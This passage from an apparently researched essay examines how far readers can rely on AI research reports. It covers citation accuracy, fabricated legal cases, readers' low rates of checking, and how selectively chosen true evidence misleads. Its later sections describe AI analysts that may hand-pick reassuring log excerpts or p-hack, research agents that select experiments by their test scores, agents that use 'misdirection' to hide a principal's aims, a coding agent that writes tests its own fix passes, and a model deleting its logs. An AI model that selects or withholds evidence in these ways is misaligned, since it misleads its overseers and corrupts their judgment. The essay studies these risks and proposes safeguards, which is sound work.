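These scores are grades for the quality of sources and support, not support rates. The AI judge and people agreed on which of two reports had better evidence in only 59% of comparisons, the lowest rate for any aspect of quality. Several authors work at Meituan, whose own system finished second overall. The scores do suggest that systems still differ widely.

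Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, came closer to testing support directly. He asked OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions taken from new papers the models could not have seen. When the models described an existing paper as answering a question almost completely, they were wrong in 34 of 43 cases. One model said a study of simulated privacy decisions had largely settled a question, but that study used different settings and much more information about each user.

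This is a harsh test because the questions were new. Few papers could have come close to answering them, so most claims of a near match were bound to be wrong. Such claims were mostly right when the question differed from a published study in only one respect.

In a follow-up, Zyskind gave the same models one cited paper at a time and asked how much of the question it answered. They rejected 31 of their 34 wrong claims. In a larger set of constructed questions, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. Many bad citations therefore seem to come from writing a whole report at once rather than from an inability to read the source. This supports delegated checking, at least for honest mistakes.

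### When the source itself is false

A citation can pass all three tests in *Cited but Not Verified* and still mislead, because the cited page may be wrong. In one of the tests by Rao and colleagues, 18% of GPT-5.1's links led to Reddit, where anyone can post under a pseudonym. A Reddit post may fully support a sentence and still be a guess. Scientific databases are safer, but Rasheed and colleagues report that fabricated AI-written papers have appeared in Google Scholar, and that investigations into paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) led the publisher Wiley to retract more than 11,300 papers by 2024.

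Several sources may also have a single origin. In 2008 an American student added a made-up claim to Wikipedia that the coati, a relative of the raccoon, was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". Newspapers repeated the name, and Wikipedia's article later cited one of them as evidence for it. AI systems make this kind of repetition much easier. A website can use them to turn one press release into twenty articles within minutes, and a research agent may then cite five of those articles as though five reporters had each investigated.

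A checker can sometimes expose this by finding the earliest version and seeing what it cites. Shared mistakes are also useful evidence. If two articles cite the same nonexistent paper, one probably copied it from the other, or both copied it from a common source. When Topaz and colleagues gave models passages that had once carried an invented reference, the models almost never invented the same one again.

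Forged documents are harder to expose, because a forger can invent the earliest version. Three technical tools help, and each proves something narrow.

A digital signature shows whether a file has changed since someone signed it. The signer's software uses a secret key to compute a short code from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can test the code. The test fails if even one character has changed. Many mail servers sign outgoing messages, so the journalist with a million pages could test some of the staff emails, if the copies are complete. A valid signature would show that the developer's server sent the message, but not that its contents were true. It also wouldn't protect against a developer that forged its own emails or logs, because the developer holds the key and can put any date on the file.

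An archived copy gives independent evidence of the date. If the Wayback Machine saved a developer's safety policy in March 2025, the developer can't plausibly claim a year later that the policy always said something else. The copy shows what the website sent to the archive that day, assuming the archive's operators are honest and nobody has hacked it. It doesn't show who wrote the page or whether the developer followed the policy.

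Content credentials are signed records attached to a photo, video or other file, stating which camera or program made it and how people edited it. They can help show that a photograph came from a real camera, but a camera will also issue genuine credentials for a photograph of a forged letter. Missing credentials prove little, since many devices don't add them and many websites remove them when people upload files.

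### An audit that would settle the question

None of these audits had people trace important claims from the report to the cited page and then to an original record. A new audit could do this for reports by current AI agents, checking the claims each conclusion depends on. Two people would separately read each cited source in full and mark the claim as supported, contradicted or not found. They would also trace each source to its origin and count several articles based on one press release as one source.

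An agent's logs would show whether it had opened the page it cited, but developers often don't release them. Of the 24 working research systems that *Autonomous Research Agents* examined, only 38% came with the random seeds or activity records needed to reproduce a run.

The audit should also include reports by human experts on the same questions, because a support rate of 70% is hard to judge without knowing what experts would score. Topaz and colleagues note that reference errors are common in peer-reviewed papers too.

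Checking about 400 claims per system would measure the support rate to within five percentage points. Human reviewers in the study by Hirsch and colleagues took about ten minutes per sentence. At that pace, two readers would spend a combined 133 hours on each system, not counting the time to trace sources to their origins. A research group could manage that, and it would be much better than relying on AI judges whose own reliability is in doubt.

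If sources supported nearly all the claims a report's conclusions depend on, and rarely shared an origin, readers could reasonably rely on the report after checking a few of its citations. If support remained near the levels reported in *Cited but Not Verified*, a citation nobody had opened would be only weak evidence for a claim. Readers could still rely on a claim once someone had read its source and confirmed that it supported the claim, but every important claim would need that check.

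## Do readers check, and do they catch errors?

Checkable evidence protects readers only if someone checks it. How much it protects them depends on how often people open a source, how often those who open it notice an error, and how often those who notice change their minds. Suppose 1,000 people read a false claim with a citation. If 10% open the source, 30% of those notice that it doesn't support the claim, and half of those stop believing the claim, the citation has corrected 15 people. The other 985 may believe the claim more firmly because it has a citation. Most studies measure only one of these rates, and a high rate for one is weak evidence about the others.

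### How often people open a source

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary with cited sources above the search results. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there was not. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

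The 1% figure is probably a little low, because Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three sources in each summary. They also reran the searches in April to see which had summaries, and some summaries may have changed by then. Even if the true rate were several times higher, most readers would not be opening any sources. Not checking is often sensible, since few people need to verify something like a shop's opening hours.

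Researchers have more reason to check, but they rarely open the sources either. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) studied logs from Asta, an AI research assistant that answers scientific questions with a cited report. Users clicked through to a paper from 5.5% of the reports that an AI judge rated high quality and 3.8% of those it rated low quality. We would expect more clicks from the low-quality reports if people clicked mainly to test doubtful claims, so they may instead click on papers that interest them.

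Asta also lets users click on a citation to see an excerpt without opening the paper, so the click-through rate understates how much they check. Users opened these excerpts 27% more often on their fourth question than on their first. This suggests that people check more when checking is easy and they have learned how to do it.

People told to judge an answer's accuracy may not look at its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students used ChatGPT's references most, hovering over about 22% and clicking on about 12%. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems that had poor references. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, and some may have already known the answers, since one question was why leaves change color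 in the fall.

How sources are displayed may affect how often people read them more than how many they cite. In *Seeing to Think* (2026), participants wrote essays with an AI system that showed them about 26 citations. They used five or six under each of the four displays tested, but those who had to expand a source to see its content went on to read sources more often.

### What a citation does for readers who don't open it

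A citation that nobody opens can still persuade people. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT, were cut to three sentences, and had zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a small number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. Some participants got relevant addresses from a Google search, while others got random ones taken from other people's questions.

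Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points over no citations. Random citations raised it by about 0.13 points, 0.27 less than relevant ones.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the 0.13 gain could easily be due to chance. Their analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. There is better evidence that citations in general raise trust, though the effect is small.

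The gap in trust between answers with random and relevant citations is puzzling, because the citations looked identical until someone hovered over them. Participants hovered over citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%. If those checks explained the whole gap, each would have had to lower trust by almost three points. The reported average for checked answers with random citations was 7.55, which is too high for a drop that large. Chance differences between the groups probably explain part of the gap.

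Ding and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between answers whose random citations were checked (7.55) and answers without citations (7.73). Even if all 193 checked answers had random citations, trust in them could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 points lower to 0.2 points higher than trust in answers without citations. The uncertainty is larger than that because only some of the 193 had random citations, and the paper doesn't give the number.

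The comparison also can't show that checking lowered anyone's trust, because participants chose which answers to check and may have chosen the ones they already doubted. Those who hovered saw only an address, which might reveal that a source was about the wrong subject. It couldn't reveal that a page on the right subject didn't support the claim, which is the more common fault in current AI reports.

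After checking a citation, participants rated the chatbot's next few answers about as highly as before, even when the citation was random. Ding and colleagues had expected trust in the chatbot to fall, but participants checked so few citations that the study could have missed a modest drop.

### When an explanation makes people worse

AI systems also explain their answers, and people can read an explanation without opening a source. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations helped 80 people judge if factual claims were true. With no help, people were right slightly less than 60% of the time. An explanation from ChatGPT or a set of relevant Wikipedia passages each raised this to about three-quarters. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, while reading the passages took about two and a half.

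Reading the passages took a minute and a half longer than reading ChatGPT's explanation and improved accuracy little on average, but it helped when ChatGPT was wrong. On the claims ChatGPT got wrong, people who read its explanation were right only about a third of the time, compared with about half the time for people with no help and slightly more for people with the passages. The one-sided AI advisers in the COVID-19 study misled people in much the same way as these explanations did.

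Other explanations do help people reject wrong answers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. In the hardest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the system also highlighted its route, because following a highlighted line is much easier than solving the maze. In easy mazes, the highlighting made little difference because people could check the answer without it. People also accepted more wrong answers when the explanations were harder to read, and fewer when the reward for accuracy was larger.

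A highlighted route resembles a certificate because readers can see when a wrong one runs into a wall. ChatGPT's explanations of false claims had no such visible sign of error, so readers could test them only by knowing the subject or looking elsewhere, which is the work the explanations seemed to save. An explanation therefore helps readers check an answer when it makes errors easier to see, and does harm when it only makes the answer more convincing.

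### Reviewers who read closely

Someone who opens a source and reads it carefully may still miss an error. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent papers with nine major planted errors to 607 reviewers for a medical journal. On the first paper, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine on average, or 29%. Training made little difference.

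These reviewers were qualified volunteers who had agreed to look for faults, so ordinary readers would probably do worse on the same papers. But checking a paper's methods is much harder than checking whether a cited page contains a particular number, so the 29% figure is a better guide to how often experts notice a flawed inference than to how often readers notice a bad citation.

### Lawyers and invented cases

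Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file, and invented cases are among the easiest errors to catch. Anyone with access to a legal database can usually look up a case in a minute or two.

In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such incidents, the lawyers stood by the decisions when the court and the other side questioned them. They submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

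The programmer Simon Willison thought at the time that the publicity would deter other lawyers, but he later called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025). Damien Charlotin started the database in April 2025, and it has grown quickly since.

| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | 149 |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 |

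The two 2025 counts come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the latest count comes from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Charlotin's database mostly includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore counts errors that somebody caught, and nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

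Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classed 64% of his confirmed or suspected British cases as involving people representing themselves and 18% as involving lawyers or their firms. People without a lawyer may not know how to look up a case or may lack access to a paid database.

Some lawyers failed to check even after someone had pointed out an error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who learned that quotations in his brief did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of what the cases said. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees in using AI. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. *ai hallucinations* (Masnick, June 2026) reports on lawyers for an American campaign group whose corrected brief contained more invented cases.

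These lawyers had learned of the error, but they treated it as a wording mistake rather than a reason to doubt the rest of the brief. Ding's participants reacted similarly when they saw a bad citation and kept trusting the chatbot.

### What the penalties changed

Penalties have become more severe since *Mata*. A Canadian lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest such figure in the country (Law Times, *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026). A New York federal judge ended a case by ruling against one lawyer's side and made him pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

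Through early 2026, there was little sign that penalties were working. In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training and judges' warnings. It fined the lawyer in that case $2,500, partly for evasive answers about the citations (Coale, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*).

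The number of new cases has since fallen. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, fewer false citations reach the courts mainly because the models invent fewer, not because lawyers check more.

Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The database grew by 1,644 cases between mid-December 2025 and late November 2026, but the quarterly counts for 2026 add up to 1,390. If those counts are based on decision dates, about 250 of the added cases are older ones that he found late, and he will probably find more from recent months too.

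Errors may also have become harder to catch. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) notes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. Readers can catch an invented case by searching for its name, but they have to read the decision to catch an invented holding in a real one.

Lawyers now use AI far more, so the penalties may still have reduced the share of AI-assisted filings with invented cases, even though the number of such filings rose. In a survey cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Finding out whether the share of filings with invented cases fell would require checking a random sample of filings from before and after a court introduced penalties, including filings nobody had questioned.

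Most of the people making these mistakes also don't face large fines. New York's state judges were not imposing them on non-lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). That seems fair to people who can't afford a lawyer, but it means their opponents and the judge have to check for errors.

### Can a few readers check for everyone?

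Defenders of the proposal can reply that most readers don't need to check, since one person's check can serve everyone. In *Mata*, for example, the lawyers who cited invented cases hadn't checked them, but the other side did, and those cases didn't decide the lawsuit.

A rough calculation suggests that checking by readers could work when many people read the same claim. Suppose 1% of readers open the source for a false claim, 30% of those notice the error, and 10% of those report it. With 10,000 readers, we should expect about three reports and a 95% chance of at least one. With 100 readers, the chance is only 3%. With one reader, as is normal for a chatbot's answer, it is practically zero. A person who asks the same question the next day may get a different answer with different citations, so a report about the first answer may not help them.

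Having many readers helps only if some of them can recognise the error. In 2025, the Australian government published a report on its welfare system, which it had bought from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000. The officials who accepted it missed several invented references. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic, spotted one because it credited a colleague with a book he knew she hadn't written. Even a large number of readers without that knowledge might have missed it. Deloitte refunded part of the fee.

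Somebody also needs a reason to spend time checking. Litigants want to discredit the other side, and a court may make the losing side pay for the checking. Without a motivated opponent, the job falls to people who may have no time for it. A Texas federal judge, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, wrote that her busy court had "scant resources to spare" for finding false AI citations. An AI report may have no opponent if its conclusions are what its readers want to hear.

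Finally, the correction has to reach the people who rely on the claim. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how legal databases now label invented citations that courts have identified, so a lawyer who looks one up can see that it is fake. Most readers of AI reports have no equivalent warning. If someone posts a correction on a forum, people who already saved the report will probably never see it.

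## How true evidence can still mislead

A report may mislead even when every source it cites is genuine and says what the report claims, because its author chose which sources to include. In Read the Sequences' *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer says only true things but can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If there are enough signs to choose from, he can always find some that favor the box. Checking the stamp would confirm that it is blue but wouldn't reveal the signs he left out.

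Yudkowsky says listeners should ask how the arguer decided what to mention. Suppose a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If they picked those three flips before seeing any results, there is an 89% chance that the coin favors heads. If they are listing every flip that came up heads, the other seven were tails, and the chance is only 6%. A video of the three flips would confirm the report in both cases.

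### Five reassuring excerpts

Suppose a reader wants to know whether an AI model is trustworthy and starts at even odds. There are 20 excerpts from the model's logs. Each looks reassuring with probability 0.7 if the model is trustworthy and 0.5 if it isn't. An AI analyst shows the reader five reassuring excerpts, and the reader confirms that all five are genuine.

If the analyst drew the five good excerpts at random, each is 1.4 times as likely to have come from a trustworthy model as from an untrustworthy one (0.7 divided by 0.5). Together they multiply the odds that the model is trustworthy by 1.4⁵, or about 5.4, which raises the probability from 50% to 84%. But an analyst trying to reassure the reader would search for five good excerpts, and there is a 99.4% chance that an untrustworthy model's logs contain at least that many. In that case, seeing the excerpts leaves the probability at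 about 50%.

Usually the reader doesn't know how the analyst chose.

| Chance that the analyst hand-picked the excerpts | Probability that the model is trustworthy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 100% | 50% |

When all five excerpts are reassuring, a 10% chance that they were hand-picked removes more than half of the reassurance. A random draw seldom produces such a set (17% of the time for a trustworthy model and 3% for an untrustworthy one), while hand-picking almost always does, so the set is itself a sign of hand-picking.

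The table assumes that hand-picking is equally likely whether or not the model is trustworthy. If the analyst is a copy of the model, it might draw fairly when the model is trustworthy and hand-pick when it isn't. In that case, five reassuring excerpts should lower the reader's confidence to 14%.

Readers can also discount selected evidence too heavily. Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence, since a blue stamp is still evidence to someone who already knows the arguments for the other side. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of listeners who allow for a speaker's agenda by considering what else the speaker could have said. If a drug company's researcher reports that "some" patients improved, for example, a listener can reason that the researcher would have said "most"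 if that were true. In the model, these listeners took longer than trusting ones to recover the truth but did so more accurately, even from speakers who only wanted to persuade.

### Whether AI analysts select

AI systems can select evidence without intending to deceive anyone. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. Each system tries several experiments and picks one to develop or report. Good practice is to choose without looking at the final test scores, because the best of many scores is partly luck.

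Researchers took sets of five experiments, ranked from best to worst, and reversed only their test scores. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the top-ranked experiment 82% of the time and never picked the bottom-ranked one. After it, the system picked the bottom-ranked one 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory picked the bottom-ranked one 1% of the time before the reversal and 10% after. A paper produced this way can report a score that is accurate but comes from the luckiest attempt.

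More recent agents can behave similarly. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) examined agents that analyzed employment data. Their p-values clustered just below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, mostly because the agents had searched among different analyses. They chose a given employment measure or statistical control between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it produced the most significant result. They also seemed to weigh which choices were sensible, and their behavior varied with the model and the context.

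*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found much less of this selection, even when researchers told two coding agents to choose, from several defensible analyses, the result that best matched a hypothesis. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and chance could explain both changes. Readers therefore can't assume they know whether an AI analyst has selected its evidence to fit a hypothesis.

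Agents may also select evidence when they have something to hide. *Trilemma* (2026) studied agents that discussed staffing on behalf of people who privately didn't want to work with a colleague called Bob. It labels arguments "misdirection" if they use true material but persuade through selection or emphasis. For instance, an agent might mention a calendar clash that anyone could verify, but leave out the person's reluctance to work with Bob.

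*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when the same process selects the evidence and benefits from the conclusion. Its example is a coding agent that repairs a security flaw and then writes tests that the repair passes. The tests are real evidence about the cases they cover, but they don't show that the flaw is gone.

AI fact-checkers may not catch the problem either. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), AI judges could rate a claim "conflicting" if, for example, it was literally true but left out important context. The judges used verdicts like this, which stop short of "supported" or "refuted", less often than they should have.

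### When silence gives the sender away

Selection would do little harm if readers could safely assume the worst about whatever a sender left out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 when that assumption is safe. Titova and Zhang explain the argument in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025). For example, suppose every AI developer has a model with a safety score from 1 to 10, where all scores are equally likely, and can prove the model's score. Buyers know this and pay more for a model they expect to score higher.

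If no developer publishes, buyers expect the average score of 5.5, so developers with a 6 or more gain by publishing. Buyers then expect a silent developer to have about a 3, so those with a 4 or 5 publish too. The average among silent developers falls to 2, then to 1.5, until only developers with a 1 have no reason to publish. Economists call this unraveling. Developers disclose without being forced to, because buyers infer a low score from silence.

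Unraveling depends on buyers knowing that the developer has a score. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a sender can hide bad evidence if senders sometimes have no evidence and can't prove they have none (recounted in Jiang 2019, *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*). Suppose half the developers never ran the safety test. Developers with scores from 1 to 4 can now stay silent, because buyers can't tell them from developers who never ran it. Buyers expect a silent developer's model to deserve a score of about 4.6, which is higher than any score those developers could publish.

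Titova and Zhang describe how unraveling can also fail when the audience only decides yes or no. If a regulator approves any model it expects to score at least 5, it may approve every silent developer's model, because the average score is 5.5. A developer whose model scores 10 then gains nothing by publishing, and its silence helps keep the average high enough for models that score 1 to be approved.

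The journalist with a million pages has Dye's problem. If the analyst reports "none found", the journalist can't tell from the report whether the analyst is hiding something.

Jiang gives the example of a hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to investors. Investors don't know when the trading began, so the manager can drop the early losses and publish a genuine record of the later weeks. Even a long record may leave out earlier losses. Similarly, a developer that publishes 200 clean test runs in a row may have started counting after the last failure.

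In Jiang's model, managers sometimes disclose early losses that they could have left out, and doing so does not lower investors' opinion of the fund. A few unflattering facts in a report are therefore weak evidence that the report is complete.

### When the listener can check only one fact

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, asked what a listener should do if a speaker knows two facts and the listener can check only one. Suppose a worker's performance in each of two past jobs is scored from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely. An employer wants to hire the worker if the two scores add up to at least 1 but has time to call only one former boss.

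If the employer ignores what the worker says, calls the first boss and hires when the number for that job is at least 1/2, the decision is wrong a quarter of the time. Letting the worker choose the boss doesn't help if the threshold stays at 1/2, because the worker will choose the better job. The best rule is to let the worker choose and raise the threshold to 2/3, which cuts the error rate to one in six. The employer then wrongly hires one applicant in nine and wrongly rejects one in 18.

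A simpler case shows that some error is unavoidable. Suppose each applicant did either well or badly in each of two jobs, and the employer wants someone who did well in both. An applicant who did well in only one can make the same claims as one who did well in both. Whichever job the employer calls about, someone who did well only in that job will pass. So the employer must sometimes reject someone who did well in both or accept someone who didn't. But for any problem with two facts, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time.

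The reader can also learn more from the 20 log excerpts by asking for 14 reassuring ones instead of accepting five. A trustworthy model's logs contain at least 14 reassuring excerpts 61% of the time, compared with 6% for an untrustworthy model. If the analyst produces them, the probability that the model is trustworthy rises to 91%, even though the analyst hand-picked them. If the analyst can't, it falls to 29%. This works only if the reader knows that there are just 20 excerpts, because an analyst with a million pages could find 14 reassuring ones for almost any model.

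In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) tested the theory on 192 people in a laboratory. A sender received two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and told a receiver what they were, truthfully or not. The receiver saw one card and then accepted or rejected the hand. Receivers earned money for accepting hands that added up to at least 11 and rejecting the others, while senders earned money whenever the receiver accepted. The sender chose which card to reveal in half the sessions, and the receiver chose in the other half.

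Senders who claimed a good hand revealed their higher card 96% of the time. Receivers made the right decision 77% of the time when the sender chose which card to reveal and 78% when the receiver chose, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rejecting every hand would have been right 56% of the time.

Receivers only partly allowed for the senders' selection. When a sender claimed a good hand and revealed a 6, they accepted more than 40% of the time, although rejecting was clearly better. When the sender chose which card to reveal, receivers would have been right 82% of the time if they had accepted only when the sender claimed a good hand and the higher card was at least a 7. When the receiver chose, they would have been right 85% of the time if they had checked the higher claim and also rejected any hand the sender was caught lying about.

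These results suggest that a reader loses little by letting someone else choose the evidence, if the reader applies a strict enough standard. But unlike readers of AI reports, the players knew the sender's motive, the number of cards and the odds of each card, and they learned the truth after each of 30 rounds.

### When cheaper checking leaves people worse informed

Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026), in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, prove that making claims easier to check can leave the public less informed. In their model, a sender wants an audience to accept something and decides how much evidence to publish. More informative evidence is harder to produce. Each person in the audience sees the evidence, then decides whether to make the effort to do a check that reveals the truth.

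Their formulas yield this example. A product has a 20% chance of being good, and customers buy it if they think the chance is at least 50%. The seller can publish a test that proves the product bad 60% of the time and otherwise raises customers' estimate to 50%. Customers can also check for themselves, and the cost of checking varies by person from zero to 83% of the harm of a wrong decision. A new tool then lowers the maximum cost to 50% of that harm.

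Before the tool arrives, publishing the test raises the share of customers who buy from 5% to 28%. The test costs as much as the seller earns from 13 percentage points of sales, so the 23-point gain justifies publishing it. After the tool arrives, more customers can tell that a good product is good without the test, and more can tell that a bad product is bad even when the test is published. Publishing would then raise the share who buy only from 8% to 20%. That 12-point gain wouldn't cover the cost of the test, so the seller stops publishing it.

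| Outcome | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Seller publishes the test | Yes | No |
| Customers who check for themselves | 24% | 40% |
| Customers who end up certain of the truth | 84% | 40% |
| Customers who decide wrongly | 8% | 12% |

Cheaper checking doesn't always have this effect. If the seller's evidence cost less than a quarter as much, the same tool would lead it to publish a more informative test, and a good result would leave customers 63% confident instead of 50%. Lukyanov and Safaryan also find that if each person's finding has a fixed chance of reaching everyone, a large enough audience comes close to knowing the truth even though the seller publishes nothing. This supports the idea that a few checkers can serve the whole public, but only where their findings reach everyone.

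The model's assumptions fit a developer that commissions an outside safety test better than they fit an AI analyst. In the model, the sender must commit to a test before knowing the result and then publish whatever it shows, whereas an analyst reads the archive before deciding what to report. Adding a page to a report takes an AI system almost no effort, so effort would rarely be its reason to withhold one. A check in the model also reveals the whole truth, while a reader who opens a page of a log learns only what is on that page. We can therefore infer little from the result about how an AI analyst would respond if checking became easier. The result does show that how often people check is a poor measure of how well informed they are.

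### Fixing the search rules in advance

A journalist could limit selection by publishing the search rules before searching. The rules would state the question, the definition of deception, the AI system that will read the archive and the instructions it will receive. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a trial's main outcome in advance, so they can't switch to a more flattering one.

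*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone can run a released AI model immediately and as often as they like. A researcher using one for analysis could therefore try fifty sets of instructions, keep the one that gave the desired answer and only then register it. Another person who reran those instructions might get the same result, which would make it look reliable. The paper proposes registering the analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet, so that nobody can test the instructions on it first.

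The journalist could get much the same protection by publishing the rules before receiving the archive. This wouldn't stop the developer from removing pages before handing over the archive, or a deceptive reading system from misapplying the rules, for example by classifying an incriminating page as outside the definition.

Fixed rules can also miss what nobody expected. A search for false reports of test results won't find a model that deleted its own logs. The journalist should be free to follow unexpected leads, as long as they disclose in the article which searches they added later. An example of deception is just as real if it turned up in an unplanned search. Planning matters more for claims about how common something is, or that it is absent.

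### Letting the reader draw the sample

If the reader picks five of the 20 excerpts at random and all five are reassuring, the calculation that gave 84% is correct, whatever the analyst wanted. The reader needs a complete numbered list, and the developer must fix that list before the reader draws the numbers. Otherwise, the developer could leave out the worst excerpts or alter the ones the reader is about to open.

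Random checks aren't always better than letting the speaker choose. In Glazer and Rubinstein's example of the two jobs, if the worker states both numbers and one is checked at random, the error rate is 1/4. It is 1/6 when the worker chooses which number to show and the bar is higher. But randomness can help when a conclusion depends on more facts. Suppose an applicant needs at least two good references out of three, and each is equally likely to be good or bad. The applicant names two, and the employer checks one of them at random. This rule is wrong 3/16 of the time, while the best rule without randomness is wrong 1/4 of the time.

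The journalist can use a random draw to learn what is common in the archive, but it will almost certainly miss one deceptive page in a million.

### Releasing the whole record

Releasing everything lets other people look for what the first analyst left out. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah measured how much this helps by giving an AI auditor research projects, half of which had a known flaw. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

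The auditor caught 32% of selective reporting cases from the paper alone and 67% with the full record. The false alarm rate hardly changed, at 25% and 27%. The auditor was an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a current model would probably do better with the full record. Even a perfect auditor would struggle with the paper alone, because it would have no access to experiments the paper leaves out.

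A record can also look complete when parts of it are missing, as Anthropic found when its July search missed a set of transcripts. If developers numbered every run when it started and promptly gave the numbers to an outside body, runs missing from a later release would be easier to notice. If a developer has good reason to withhold some runs, as Anthropic did, an independent inspector could read them privately and say whether they change the conclusion, although the public would then have to trust the inspector.

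### Appointing an opposing searcher

Courts deal with clever arguers by having one argue each side. According to Yudkowsky, the theory is that somebody always has a motive to present any given piece of evidence, so the court sees all of it. He thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious investigator when a question has only two possible answers, but worse when it has many sides.

An opponent helps less if each side can stop early. Suppose one analyst shows five reassuring excerpts out of the 20 and another shows five alarming ones. A trustworthy model's logs contain at least five alarming excerpts 76% of the time, so the reader learns little and should put the probability that the model is trustworthy at about 44%. If both sides must instead show every excerpt that supports them, and the count is 14 reassuring to six alarming, that probability is 84%. The journalist should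 therefore ask each side for all the relevant evidence it can find, or at least a count, and not just its best examples.

The opponent also needs access to the same archive and a real reason to search it. If the opponent is an AI system that shares the first system's blind spots or motives, both may pass over the same page. A lawyer for someone harmed by the developer's model would have a stronger motive, and could use several AI systems to search.

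Even a well-run debate tests only the claim in dispute. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The side arguing that it is unsafe may be right, and may prove it honestly, while choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. If the debate is only about safety, the opponent has no reason to dispute that suggestion. The audience would correctly conclude that the bridge is unsafe, but would also leave with an untested belief about who was to blame.

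## What computations and formal proofs settle

A complete formal proof covers every case, so nobody can make a false theorem look true by omitting the awkward ones, the way an analyst can make a bad model look good by omitting its worst logs. Formal proofs can therefore support universal claims, which are the hardest kind to support with documents. AI systems now write such proofs in very large numbers, and people can check them without trusting the systems.

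### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. The proofs described below use Lean, a proof assistant and programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs.

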